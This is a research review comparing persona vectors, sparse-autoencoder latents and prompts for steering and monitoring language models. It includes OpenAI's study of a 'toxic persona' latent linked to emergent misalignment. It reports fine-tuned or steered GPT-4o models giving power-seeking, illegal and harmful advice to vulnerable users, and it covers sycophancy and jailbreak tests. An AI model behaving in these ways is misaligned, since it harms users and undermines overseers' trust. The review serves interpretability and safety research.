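Heyman and Vandeputte combined vectors with prompts, as Panickssery and colleagues did for traits in their Llama 2 experiment. In both studies, a second instruction might have helped as much as the vector did. Heyman and Vandeputte also didn't require the combination's output to be as coherent as the output from the prompt alone.

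### Fifty behaviours and an apparent tie

Vectors look much better in other experiments. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built a vector for each behaviour from the usual contrasting prompts and added it at layer 15. For prompting, they used a one-line template that stated who the model was and then gave the question. GPT-4.1 scored the responses.

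On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting scored 87.9. On misalignment behaviours, which included deception and sycophancy, the scores were 71.3 and 69.4. Steering scored far lower than prompting on familiar types such as pirates and vegan advocates (67.1 against 88.7) and on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1).

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. This is plausible and fits Xu's finding that a model keeps drawing on the persona text while it answers. The name "Marie Curie" in a prompt lets the model retrieve whatever biographical fact a question requires, while a vector adds the same average to every answer. But Bas and Novak steered at only one layer, and other layers might have suited these characters better.

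The near ties don't survive a look at the text. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the question fell to 44.0, while the two prompted models scored 78.6 and 82.4. One way to include quality is the harmonic mean, which AxBench, the main benchmark for steering methods, uses because a single low score pulls it down sharply. For personality traits, steering then gets

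$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{90.8} + \frac{1}{49.3} + \frac{1}{44.0}} \approx 56$$

The same calculation gives prompting about 85, even with the lower of the two relevance scores. For misalignment behaviours, the results are about 53 and 78. These figures are rough because the coherence and relevance averages cover all 50 behaviours, and those scores may have fallen less for personality traits than for public figures. They still agree in direction with the coherence-matched test, which used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

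Among single behaviours, steering had its largest advantage over prompting on hallucination, where it scored more than 60 points higher. This may partly reflect the same loss of quality, since a judge could easily mistake a rambling, irrelevant answer for a hallucinated one. Bas and Novak also found that trait scores peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell as the coefficient increased. They could not tell in advance which vectors would work, as the gap between a vector's positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well it steered (r = −0.045).

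### Emotions and the Big Five

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared prompts, vectors and fine-tuning as ways to produce these traits and emotions in four models. They found that prompting was the most effective overall.

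Their emotion results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model show the trade-off between producing an emotion and keeping the text coherent. A prompt with a few examples produced the intended emotion in 87.3% of open-ended answers, with an average coherence of 4.3 out of 5. A plain instruction did so in 77.5%. The better vectors, added at two middle layers, were roughly as effective as the plain instruction, at about 75%, but the text was slightly less coherent, scoring just under 4. One direction added at all layers reached 92.4%, more than any prompt, but coherence fell to 1.7.

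Prompts generally did better than vectors on four of the five traits. The exception was extraversion, where a vector at a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on two of three measures (a set of situational questions and a classifier of writing style). On this trait, the few-shot prompt drove nearly all the situational answers to the maximum score, so they hardly varied.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found a wider gap between prompting and steering. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find directions that track the trait scores. Steering along the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose to describe itself, from ones like "I have little to say" to ones like "I am the life of the party", but they saw little change in its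 open-ended answers. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength they tried.

The vector was at a disadvantage in this test, so the result is weaker evidence that prompts override vectors than it looks. Frising and Balcells added the vector at every layer but only at the last token of the prompt, whereas persona vectors normally act on every token of the response. The model could attend to the character description at any point.

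### Three attention heads

A persona vector can override a prompt when it acts on every response token. When Izawa and colleagues instructed models to show a trait and then subtracted the trait's vector, the trait weakened or disappeared. The loss of text quality depended on where they intervened.

An attention block consists of several heads, each of which combines information from earlier tokens in a different way. To find the heads that matter for personas, Izawa and colleagues computed a persona vector from each head's output and measured how much it contributed to the vector for the whole block. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same three heads in one layer contributed most for all six personas, including "evil" and "humorous". The researchers call these three "style modulation heads".

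Steering only these heads usually did less damage than steering the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues averaged the best achievable trait control over coherence levels of 80 and above, with 100 as a perfect score. For eliciting humour from Qwen, the usual residual-stream steering scored 17.8 and steering the three heads scored 60.7. For suppressing prompted humour in Llama, the scores were 40.7 and 100. Steering the heads scored best in eleven of the twelve combinations of persona and task for Qwen and in nine for Llama, where the exceptions were eliciting evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

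The comparison was between places to steer, so these results don't show that head steering beats a prompt. The eliciting test was also unusually hard because the vector had to counteract an instruction that suppressed the trait, which may be one reason the residual-stream scores were so low.

Izawa and colleagues instructed Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of the high-contribution heads to zero, starting with the three main ones and continuing into two other layers. Trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads had no such effect. So the instruction depends on components through which steering also acts, which prompting alone couldn't have revealed. This experiment is close to the removal test proposed in the previous section, but zeroing a head also removes whatever it carries that has nothing to do with the persona. The pattern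 may also be less tidy in bigger models, since Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of a model with 12 billion parameters and another with 30 billion.

### Borrowed vectors for sycophancy

A developer with an existing library of vectors may be able to reuse them for unplanned purposes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, used role vectors released by Lu and colleagues to reduce sycophancy. It compared the "skeptic", "devil's advocate" and "judge" vectors with one built for that purpose by Contrastive Activation Addition, from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

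The test contained 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Kelkar and colleagues measured, on a log-odds scale, how strongly the model preferred the answer that agreed with the user. On average, the three role vectors reduced this preference 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Every role vector was nonetheless nearly at right angles to the purpose-built one.

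The Qwen figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy in that model, by 0.76 on average against 1.70 to 2.27 for the role vectors. The random vectors' effects varied so widely that the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect, and the role vectors' effects were clearly larger. Log-odds can also overstate how much a vector changes the model's choices. In Qwen, the "judge" vector achieved 86% of the purpose-built vector's log-odds reduction, but it lowered the share of sycophantic choices by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the purpose-built vector.

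The role names were an unreliable guide to each vector's effect on sycophancy. Steering towards "scientist" and "contrarian" reduced it in Gemma, but the setting chosen for Qwen steered away from those roles. Agreeable roles such as "peacekeeper" did not reliably increase sycophancy. A developer would therefore need sycophancy data to choose each vector's sign and strength, which makes borrowing a vector less appealing.

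Kelkar and colleagues tested neither a prompt nor a persona vector for sycophancy itself. The obvious alternative is to prompt the model to answer as a skeptic, which doesn't require access to its activations. Their experiment supports reusing vectors for someone who has already decided to steer, but gives no reason to prefer steering to prompting.

### Turning a direction into a prompt

A persona direction could also help someone find a better prompt. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, search for a short text $t$ that moves the model away from an unwanted trait. If $e(t)$ is the activation at the end of the text and $v$ is the persona direction, the search maximises

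$$f(t) = -\frac{\langle e(t), v \rangle}{\lVert e(t) \rVert}$$

A second term penalizes token sequences that the model finds improbable. The search starts from 100 candidates of eight tokens each, uses the gradient to choose promising token swaps, keeps the best results and repeats this a thousand times. One version, RESGA, takes its direction from a difference in means, and the other, SAEGA, combines 20 latents from a sparse autoencoder.

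Saini and colleagues tested both on sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for short-term rewards in three models. Averaged over the nine combinations of trait and model, the models chose the undesirable answer 62.4% of the time without intervention, 55.5% with a handwritten instruction and 56.1% with ordinary steering. RESGA reduced this to 45.8% and SAEGA to 46.4%.

But ProTeGi came close, averaging 47.4% without access to the tested model's activations. It uses GPT-4o to criticise a prompt and rewrite it. RESGA did better in seven of the nine combinations, but scored 17.5 percentage points lower than ProTeGi on short-term rewards in Qwen.

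The persona direction contributes to the prompt search. When a random direction replaced it, sycophancy returned to about its original level. Optimising the model's answers instead of a direction gave worse results than RESGA in eight of nine cases. So a persona direction can be a better target for a prompt search than the model's output, even if a language model that rewrites prompts does nearly as well.

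Many of the resulting prompts are unreadable. One that reduced sycophancy in Llama was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," which does not read as a request for honesty. Starting the search from a natural sentence helps. The search changed "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary" to "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet", and the error rate fell from 69.2% to 56.3%.

Some prompts also worked by exploiting the answer labels. The sycophantic answer was often option A, and certain RESGA prompts contained the letter B, which makes a model more likely to answer B. Saini and colleagues count 50% on the sycophancy test as a perfect result, but a model that chose at random would also score 50%, so the multiple-choice format can't distinguish a balanced model from one whose answers don't depend on the question.

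### Reasons to steer anyway

Defenders of persona vectors can accept most of these scores and argue that peak trait expression is the wrong thing to measure. For example, they can argue that a coefficient gives finer control over a trait's strength than an instruction does. *PERSONA* reports trait scores of 23.2, 45.4, 85.0 and 97.7 for coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2 along an "outgoing" vector. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared vectors with prompts and found that asking for a strong emotion instead of a medium one raised the success of their few-shot prompt only from 84.6% to 87.3%, while changing a vector's coefficient from 3 to 5 raised its success from 50.3% to 74.5%. This finer control is the best-supported advantage of steering, but the same change in coefficient lowered coherence from 4.6 to 3.9, and some traits barely respond. In *PERSONA*, a coefficient of 2 raised "self-interested"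 only from 7.7 to 20.8, probably because safety training works against it.

A vector also takes up no space in the context window. This saves little over a one-sentence instruction, but it could matter for prompts with many examples, which were the strongest in the emotion tests. The saving disappears if the system has to work out the right coefficients for each reply. The adaptive version of *PERSONA* does this by first running the model an extra time, with a prompt to identify the traits that suit the situation.

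Vectors can also be combined. In *PERSONA*, the sum of the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both traits on a behavioural version of a standard questionnaire, and subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high while lowering agreeableness. The method scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark where fine-tuning scored 9.61, so vectors can be a serious substitute for retraining. It is less clear whether they combine traits better than prompts do. A prompt can also ask for someone outgoing but unsympathetic, and the questionnaire experiment compared the combined vectors only with the unsteered model. Vectors for different traits also overlap. "Nervous" and "careless" point in partly the same direction, so adding one brings in some of the other.

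Suppressing traits may be the most practical use of persona vectors, since developers more often want less sycophancy than more. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence held up for longer when they steered away from a trait than towards it. But steering does not consistently beat a handwritten instruction. Saini and colleagues reduced Llama's sycophancy from 72.5% to 54.5% with ordinary steering, but only to 70.5% with the instruction. In Qwen the instruction did better (72%, against 79% for steering), and in Gemma sycophancy was 80% with both. The case for vectors is stronger when a user deliberately prompts for a harmful persona, because the developer's vector acts on every token whatever the user writes. The results on prompted traits suggest that this can work, but Izawa and colleagues did not test whether a firm opposing instruction would have done the same.

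## Benchmarks: sparse autoencoders against prompts, probes and mean differences

The controlled tests covered only a few traits each, and few of them included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which persona latents come from. Larger benchmarks compare SAEs with prompts, probes and mean differences on hundreds of concepts, though most of these are topics or kinds of wording rather than characters. SAE latents usually perform worse than simpler methods. Mean differences, the basis of persona vectors, detect concepts well but are poor at making a model express them.

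### How AxBench works

The main benchmark is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025). *AxBench* tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in both the two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents with automatically written descriptions, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. This ought to have favoured SAEs.

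For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses. Methods that need labelled examples learned from these 144 responses. In the detection test, each method had to judge whether a text contained the concept. Some texts were hard cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

The steering test measured how well each method made a model include a given concept in its answers to everyday instructions. A language-model judge gave every answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, and it is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

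Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give two examples from their own run of the test. They steered Gemma with an "alcohol" latent and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly, then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response was rated 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a "China" latent, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response was rated 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, for an overall score of 0.

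The table gives the main results, averaged over the layers tested.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompt (a judge for detection, an instruction for steering) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
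| Bag of words | 0.914 | n/a |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small add-on matrices | n/a | 0.615 |

### Good detectors, poor steering vectors

The bag-of-words method counts the words in a text and doesn't use the model's activations. It scored 0.914, 0.028 below the difference in means, so most of the detection task can be done from vocabulary alone. The prompted judge also scored close to the best method, without any training examples. Its three-point scale probably lowered its score, because AUROC gives only half credit when a positive and a negative example tie. These results suggest that activations add little accuracy when a concept is visible in the text. The test doesn't cover traits that a model has but doesn't show.

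Steering produced much larger gaps. Ratings are whole numbers, so an average of 0.239 means that at most 24% of answers earned any credit. For SAE latents chosen by description, the maximum is 17%. With prompts, at least 44% of answers earned credit.

A direction can detect a concept well and still steer poorly. The linear probe nearly tied for first at detection but steered worse than the SAE latents. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. A detector only needs a direction along which the two groups of texts differ, and that difference can be a by-product of the concept and have little effect on later layers.

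According to the paper's subtitle, simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs). This counts against persona latents, which are SAE latents, on both detection and steering. A persona vector is a difference in means, one of the baselines that beat SAEs on detection. On steering, however, the difference in means scored about a quarter as much as the prompt. It beat the SAE latent on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, compared with 94.5% for the prompt.

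AxBench computed its mean differences using negative examples that answered unrelated instructions, whereas persona vectors compare answers to the same questions under opposite instructions. The AxBench vectors may therefore encode the subject of the instructions as well as the concept. Persona vectors should have less of this problem, but they also scored far below prompts in the coherence-matched tests of persona traits.

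### Classifiers built from many latents

AxBench used one latent at a time, which may be unfair to SAEs if a concept is spread over several. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) let classifiers combine up to 128 latents in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They expected SAEs to help most when training data was poor, because a classifier that chooses among meaningful concepts should be less likely to fit noise.

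They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token. They then trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared this classifier with five standard kinds trained directly on the model's activations.

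The comparison imitated a practitioner who tries every available classifier, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, this practitioner would have chosen an SAE classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAEs available slightly lowered average performance on new data. Adding SAEs gave no average benefit with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up 5% of the data. SAE classifiers did not beat logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and they often generalized worse on eight tasks where the new data differed in kind from the training data.

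In one of these failures, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. A persona latent that seems to represent malice might likewise respond only in the languages or styles in which people checked it.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers. The Anthropic researchers had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE classifiers did best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the rival classifiers could also use the whole text, so much of the apparent benefit had come from reading more tokens. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, performance rose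 slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on a broader concept, harmful intent in a user's request. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, some wrapped in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. They tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks.

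An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

SAEs also lose information when they reconstruct activations, which explains part of the gap. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the new prompts.

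The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this test. Smith and colleagues also cited the results from AxBench and from Kantamneni and colleagues, a failed attempt to remove knowledge from a model with SAEs, and known defects such as latents that miss cases they should cover. They kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour, but argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives.

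The team did not reject directions in general. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, 2025) describes its later preference for measurable tasks connected to safety goals. Nanda draws on work at Anthropic about whether models notice they are being tested, in which simple activation steering worked better than complex methods.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the harmful-intent test showed. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because using only a few concepts doesn't guarantee that a classifier will generalize better. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for instance by removing those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to rank the latents by relevance. Keeping only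 the top-ranked latent raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, which was small compared with the loss from the shift.

Nanda replied that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts. This is a strong reply if the goal is monitoring, where only the classifier's performance matters. Marks also pointed out that a linear probe isn't an interpretability method if people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. By that standard, a persona vector used only to detect a trait is also an ordinary classifier, and its success gives little support to interpretability.

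### Bad latents or bad labels?

Wu and colleagues concede that the low SAE scores partly reflect Neuronpedia's descriptions, which favour individual words over abstract ideas. Automatic descriptions can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian examples in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.989, although a language model had described it as responding to names of researchers and scientific authors. A benchmark based on that description would check whether steering with the latent produced text about scientific authors, and would record a failure.

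Jørgensen and Hansen therefore replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, question-and-answer forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for tags that this share predicted well. They dropped rare tags and latents that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Then they ran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, with a separate steering strength for each latent.

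For several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench, far above the original SAE score, but still worse than prompts. They nearly matched prompts on the concept rating alone, so most of the gap came from less relevant or less fluent answers.

The comparison with LoRA favours the latents because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the latents were tested on simpler ones such as baseball. Prompts also scored higher on the simpler concepts, and LoRA probably would have too. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so their results show that some latents steer well, not that a typical one does. The selected latents beat random ones even when Jørgensen and Hansen went back to the Neuronpedia descriptions, so part of the improvement came from choosing better latents rather than from labelling them better. They also failed to get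 good steering from SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

The judge sometimes missed a concept that was present. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a "training" latent and asked the model to draw a house in text characters, it built the house from the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The judge gave this 0 for the concept. Such errors may lower the scores of latents whose effects are real but differ slightly from their labels.

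Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend latents over prompts in practice, and describe steering with them as "controlled damage" to the model. They consider steering useful for research, because if steering with a latent produces the concept its label describes, that is causal evidence that the label is right.

### Activation methods that beat the prompt

Some newer activation methods score higher than the prompt on AxBench. The table shows the scores for layer 20 of each model, though some methods also act on other layers.

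| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Vector trained to imitate prompting, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, strength varies by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

The trained vectors are those of Heyman and Vandeputte. On the larger model, one constant vector at one layer scored 0.903, almost three times as much as the difference in means at the same layer. The difference in means therefore does badly mostly because of how it computes a direction, not because one direction is not enough. This effect is much weaker on the smaller model.

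The all-layer version leads the prompt by 0.045 on the larger model. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this lead to stronger expression of the concept. On the smaller model, the higher score came with noticeably less relevant answers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran the prompt baseline on the 9B model and got 1.079 with a standard deviation of 0.23. If 0.23 is the spread across concepts, a lead of 0.045 could be reliable over 500 concepts, but it is small compared with the variation between them.

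HyperSteer and FLAS work differently, because they use a trained network that takes a description of the concept as input. HyperSteer's network generates a steering vector from the description, while FLAS shifts the activations in three successive steps. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained FLAS on about 16,000 concepts. On concepts absent from its training, FLAS scored 1.113 on the 9B model against 1.091 for the prompt, while HyperSteer fell to 0.934. FLAS's lead of 0.022 over the prompt may be noise, since its corresponding score on the smaller model had a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.046. When Jin and colleagues blocked the part of FLAS that processes the description, its score on the smaller model fell from 1.015 to 0.109. FLAS is thus more like another way of instructing a model than a direction found inside it.

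AxBench's score also leaves out many kinds of damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on AxBench's concepts and also measured knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. Every activation method that produced more of the concept than prompting also caused more side effects on average. In English on the 2B model, for example, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method raised the concept rating by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.96 and 0.11 for prompting.

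The difference in means did poorly in this comparison as well. It raised the concept rating by 0.31 but lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, it kept 46% of its overall benefit, while the all-layer method kept 92% and prompting kept all of its benefit. Its one strength was reaching much of its full effect with only a few examples.

Steering saves too little memory and computation over prompting to make up for these losses. Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, calculates that in a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, a 100-token steering prompt adds about 2.5% to the memory for storing the context and less than 0.1% to computation. Wu makes an exception for suppressing a concept when users try to override the developer's instructions, because interventions trained with a method called RePS withstood jailbreaks that defeated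 suppression prompts. This supports using steering to resist a user's prompt, but the evidence comes from trained interventions rather than from mean differences or SAE latents.

### From named concepts to unnamed personas

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that AxBench's concepts are often fine-grained and are not organised by subject or level. A persona latent is supposed to be broad, representing malice in medical advice as well as in small talk, for example. AxBench's low SAE average is therefore fairly weak evidence about persona latents. The DeepMind test is more relevant because harmful intent is also a broad concept, and there a single latent failed where a simple probe succeeded. But harmful intent in that test was a property of the user's request, not of the model's character.

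AxBench also selected latents by their descriptions, while the OpenAI researchers kept those with the strongest measured effect on misalignment. AxBench's low scores are compatible with OpenAI's success, because a dictionary may contain a few excellent latents among many poor ones. Jørgensen and Hansen's work also suggests this.

The largest difference is that these benchmarks specify the concept in advance. Every method compared with the SAE starts from labelled examples or a written description, which someone who doesn't yet know what has gone wrong with a model won't have. The closest thing to a test of whether SAEs can reveal unknown concepts comes from flaws that researchers found in their own data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues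 found a punctuation latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. In that dataset, the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

But SAEs weren't necessary for the second discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary logistic regression for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE was still more convenient, because researchers could read ready-made descriptions instead of working out what a new direction meant. They had also used the SAE to find the problem first, and a known flaw is easier to find with a second method.

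Marks thinks SAEs are also useful when people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, Marks and others removed gender-related latents from a classifier of people's professions without using labelled examples of gender. However, deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too.

Similar baselines exist for persona latents. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning gives two groups of activations, so researchers can compute a difference in means without naming a trait, then read the texts whose activations lie furthest along it. However, this average blends everything that fine-tuning changed, while an SAE can list several changes separately. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs have this advantage in theory, but none of these benchmarks measures whether researchers learn anything from the separate latents that they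 would miss with a single average.

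## A case study: OpenAI's toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues studied a kind of problem that those benchmarks leave out. Their fine-tuned GPT-4o models had become malicious in ways they had not been directly trained to be, and the researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the models. Their study, released in June 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the main evidence that persona latents are useful. It also claims, unusually directly, that a persona direction can reveal a problem before an output test does.

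### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before it is trained to act as an assistant. They guessed that the concepts behind emergent misalignment form while a model learns to predict ordinary text. Only 64 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents are active on any one token.

Wang and colleagues compared the original GPT-4o with nine fine-tuned versions, each trained on about 6,000 examples of either insecure code or obviously wrong advice on a subject such as health, law or mathematics. They ranked the latents by their average rise in activation on the 44 test prompts, kept the top 1,000, and steered the original model with each at a fixed strength. For the most promising ones, they then adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the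 strongest effect on misalignment.

Latents are numbered by their average rise, so nine rose more than the toxic persona latent, which is #10. Steering and a grader with a rubric for malice singled it out, rather than the size of its rise.

The texts that activate latent #10 most strongly are mostly quotes from unpleasant people. The examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, include a German airman laughing about an attack on an English town and a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction. In chat logs, the latent is most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcastic text, such as a mock guide to running a hostile workplace. But some of the ten latents have vague labels, such as "misc. fiction/narration".

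### What latent #10 does to the model

Steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 made 57% of its answers misaligned. The figure was 43% for the sarcastic-advice latent and below 10% for five of the ten latents. Wang and colleagues also compared steered and fine-tuned models on a wider set of behaviours. The table shows the percentage of answers with each behaviour, and the bad-advice column gives the range over eight models.

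| Behaviour | Original GPT-4o | Steered with latent #10 | Trained on bad advice | Trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0 | 57 | 56–71 | 20 |
| Power-seeking | 0 | 68 | 59–79 | 33 |
| Illegal recommendations | 0 | 54 | 83–96 | 14 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 1 | 34 | 85–92 | 22 |
| Hallucinating facts | 0 | 16 | 98–100 | 68 |
| Factual incorrectness | 0 | 0 | 61–92 | 12 |

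The latent reproduces much of the malice but none of the factual errors, which are closest to what the bad-advice models learned. So it accounts for only part of the change. No single latent, including this one, matched a fine-tuned model's profile.

The separate latents did suggest a more detailed explanation. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in the "sarcasm in fiction" latent than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and also gave more satirical or absurd answers. A single average over all the changes would have mixed sarcasm with malice. The evidence is weak because this comparison used one training run per dataset and the grader could recognise satirical answers without the latent.

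Steering away from latent #10 reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but some remained in the model trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI says in a footnote that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", because steered answers are sometimes incoherent or stop abruptly.

One of the latents that had become less active was better for repairing the models. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 post, Tom Dupré la Tour repeated the search on the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The one that fell furthest responds to plain explanatory writing and to the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. Adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Many of these "protective" latents could restore good behaviour,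 but subtracting them did little to make the original model malicious, whereas latent #10 could be used for both.

Still, a developer can repair such a model more simply by training it on a small number of good examples. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had a misalignment score of 17.7% after training on insecure code. Further training on 120 examples of secure code lowered the score to 0.1%, while using 120 correct health answers instead lowered it to 0.5%.

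### Perfect separation

The rise in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all nine subjects, and so did the output test. Wang and colleagues used that test to decide which models counted as misaligned, and every model trained on correct data scored exactly 0% on it. The latent therefore matched the output test on these models and could not have done better.

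Checking the latent may have taken less work than the output test, because the average rise in its activation on a single prompt was enough to tell the two groups apart, while the output test needed many graded answers. But it first requires training a sparse autoencoder, which took 136 billion tokens here, though one autoencoder can be used for many fine-tuned models.

The result is also partly circular, because nine of the misaligned models were used in selecting the latent. I don't think this explains much of the result, though, since the latent also identified the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which were not used in the ranking.

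Some models fine-tuned on answers and code written by people became slightly incoherent after 5 to 10 training steps and gave a few misaligned answers. One of them, trained on ordinary Python functions, was 2% misaligned and 8% incoherent. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested urinating there every morning "to assert dominance". Latent #10 was not very active in the models trained on human data. Wang and colleagues infer that the misaligned answers aren't real emergent misalignment. This is plausible, because the answers almost vanished when they set a limit on incoherence. But a developer who relied on the latent alone would have missed those answers.

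### The warning at 5% bad data

The main evidence for an early-warning system comes from fine-tuning on mixtures of good and bad data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. The activation of latent #10 rose substantially when just 5% of the examples were bad, for both insecure code and subtly wrong health advice. They report that the misalignment score was still 0% at that share.

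With code, the score stayed at 0.0% when half of the data was bad and reached 0.7% when three quarters was bad. With health advice, it rose sooner, to 5.8% when a quarter of the data was bad. Code is the better example because the health chart is unclear about whether the score was 0.0% or 0.2% when 5% of the data was bad.

"Early" here refers to the share of bad data, not to time. Each mixture produced a separate model, and nothing suggests that the 5% model would have turned malicious later. The latent showed a slight shift in this model, in the same direction as the much larger shift in models trained on worse data.

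A score of 0% rules out more when the grader has read more answers, and the paper's percentages suggest that it read about 1,100 per model. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues attribute a score of 0.1% to a single answer, which implies a total of between about 670 and 2,000. They also report shares of 28% and 8% for individual prompts, which fit 25 answers per prompt, or 1,100 across the 44 prompts.

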